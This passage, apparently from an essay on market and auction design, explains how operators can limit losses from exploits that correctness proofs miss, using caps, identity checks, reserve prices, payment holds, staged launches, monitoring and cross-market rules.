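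The proof covers only the modelled game, so it does not protect against collusion, common ownership, unpaid bids or software errors. More capable participants are more likely to notice these gaps, so as participants improve, more of the remaining risk comes from what the proof left out.

### Limiting the loss

An operator can also limit the damage from an exploit it hasn't foreseen. If each account can take out at most $10,000 a day and the operator notices a problem within three days, one account can take at most $30,000. This limit holds however the exploit works. But a participant with nine accounts under false identities could take $270,000, so the operator also needs reliable identity checks.

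A reserve price is another kind of cap. If a seller would get $50 million for a licence elsewhere and sets that as the reserve, clever bidding can't leave the seller with less, as long as the winner pays.

An operator that holds payments for 30 days can cancel the profits from any exploit it discovers in that time. Only the operator should be able to reverse a transaction, because bidders in Australia's satellite television sale exploited their freedom to withdraw. Reversal also can't undo some harm, since a bidder who lost a licence to a cheat may have closed the business that needed it.

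A staged launch limits how much is at stake while the operator is still learning, but a patient participant can get around this by waiting. If the first stage covers 5% of the market and using an exploit there would reveal it, a participant who has found one does better to save it for the full launch, unless they think it is more than 95% likely to have stopped working by then. The absence of exploits in the first stage is therefore weak evidence that nobody has found one.

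Monitoring can catch an exploit that nobody predicted if the exploit affects something the operator measures. Totals of JP Morgan's make-whole payments would have looked odd even to someone who couldn't explain the bidding. Alarms based on the simulation's own forecasts are less reliable, because they can miss the same exploits the simulation missed. For example, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was no use as an alarm when KataGo was about to lose.

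All these safeguards depend on what the operator can see and control. Suppose a trader can move an auction's closing price by $1, and she also holds contracts in another market, covering 50 million units, whose payout depends on that price. A $1 million cap on auction profits won't stop her from making $50 million on the contracts. She may even lose money in the auction, so her bidding wouldn't look like a successful exploit. To limit her profit on the contracts, the operator or a regulator would need a rule that covers the other market, such as a limit on the contracts a bidder may hold.
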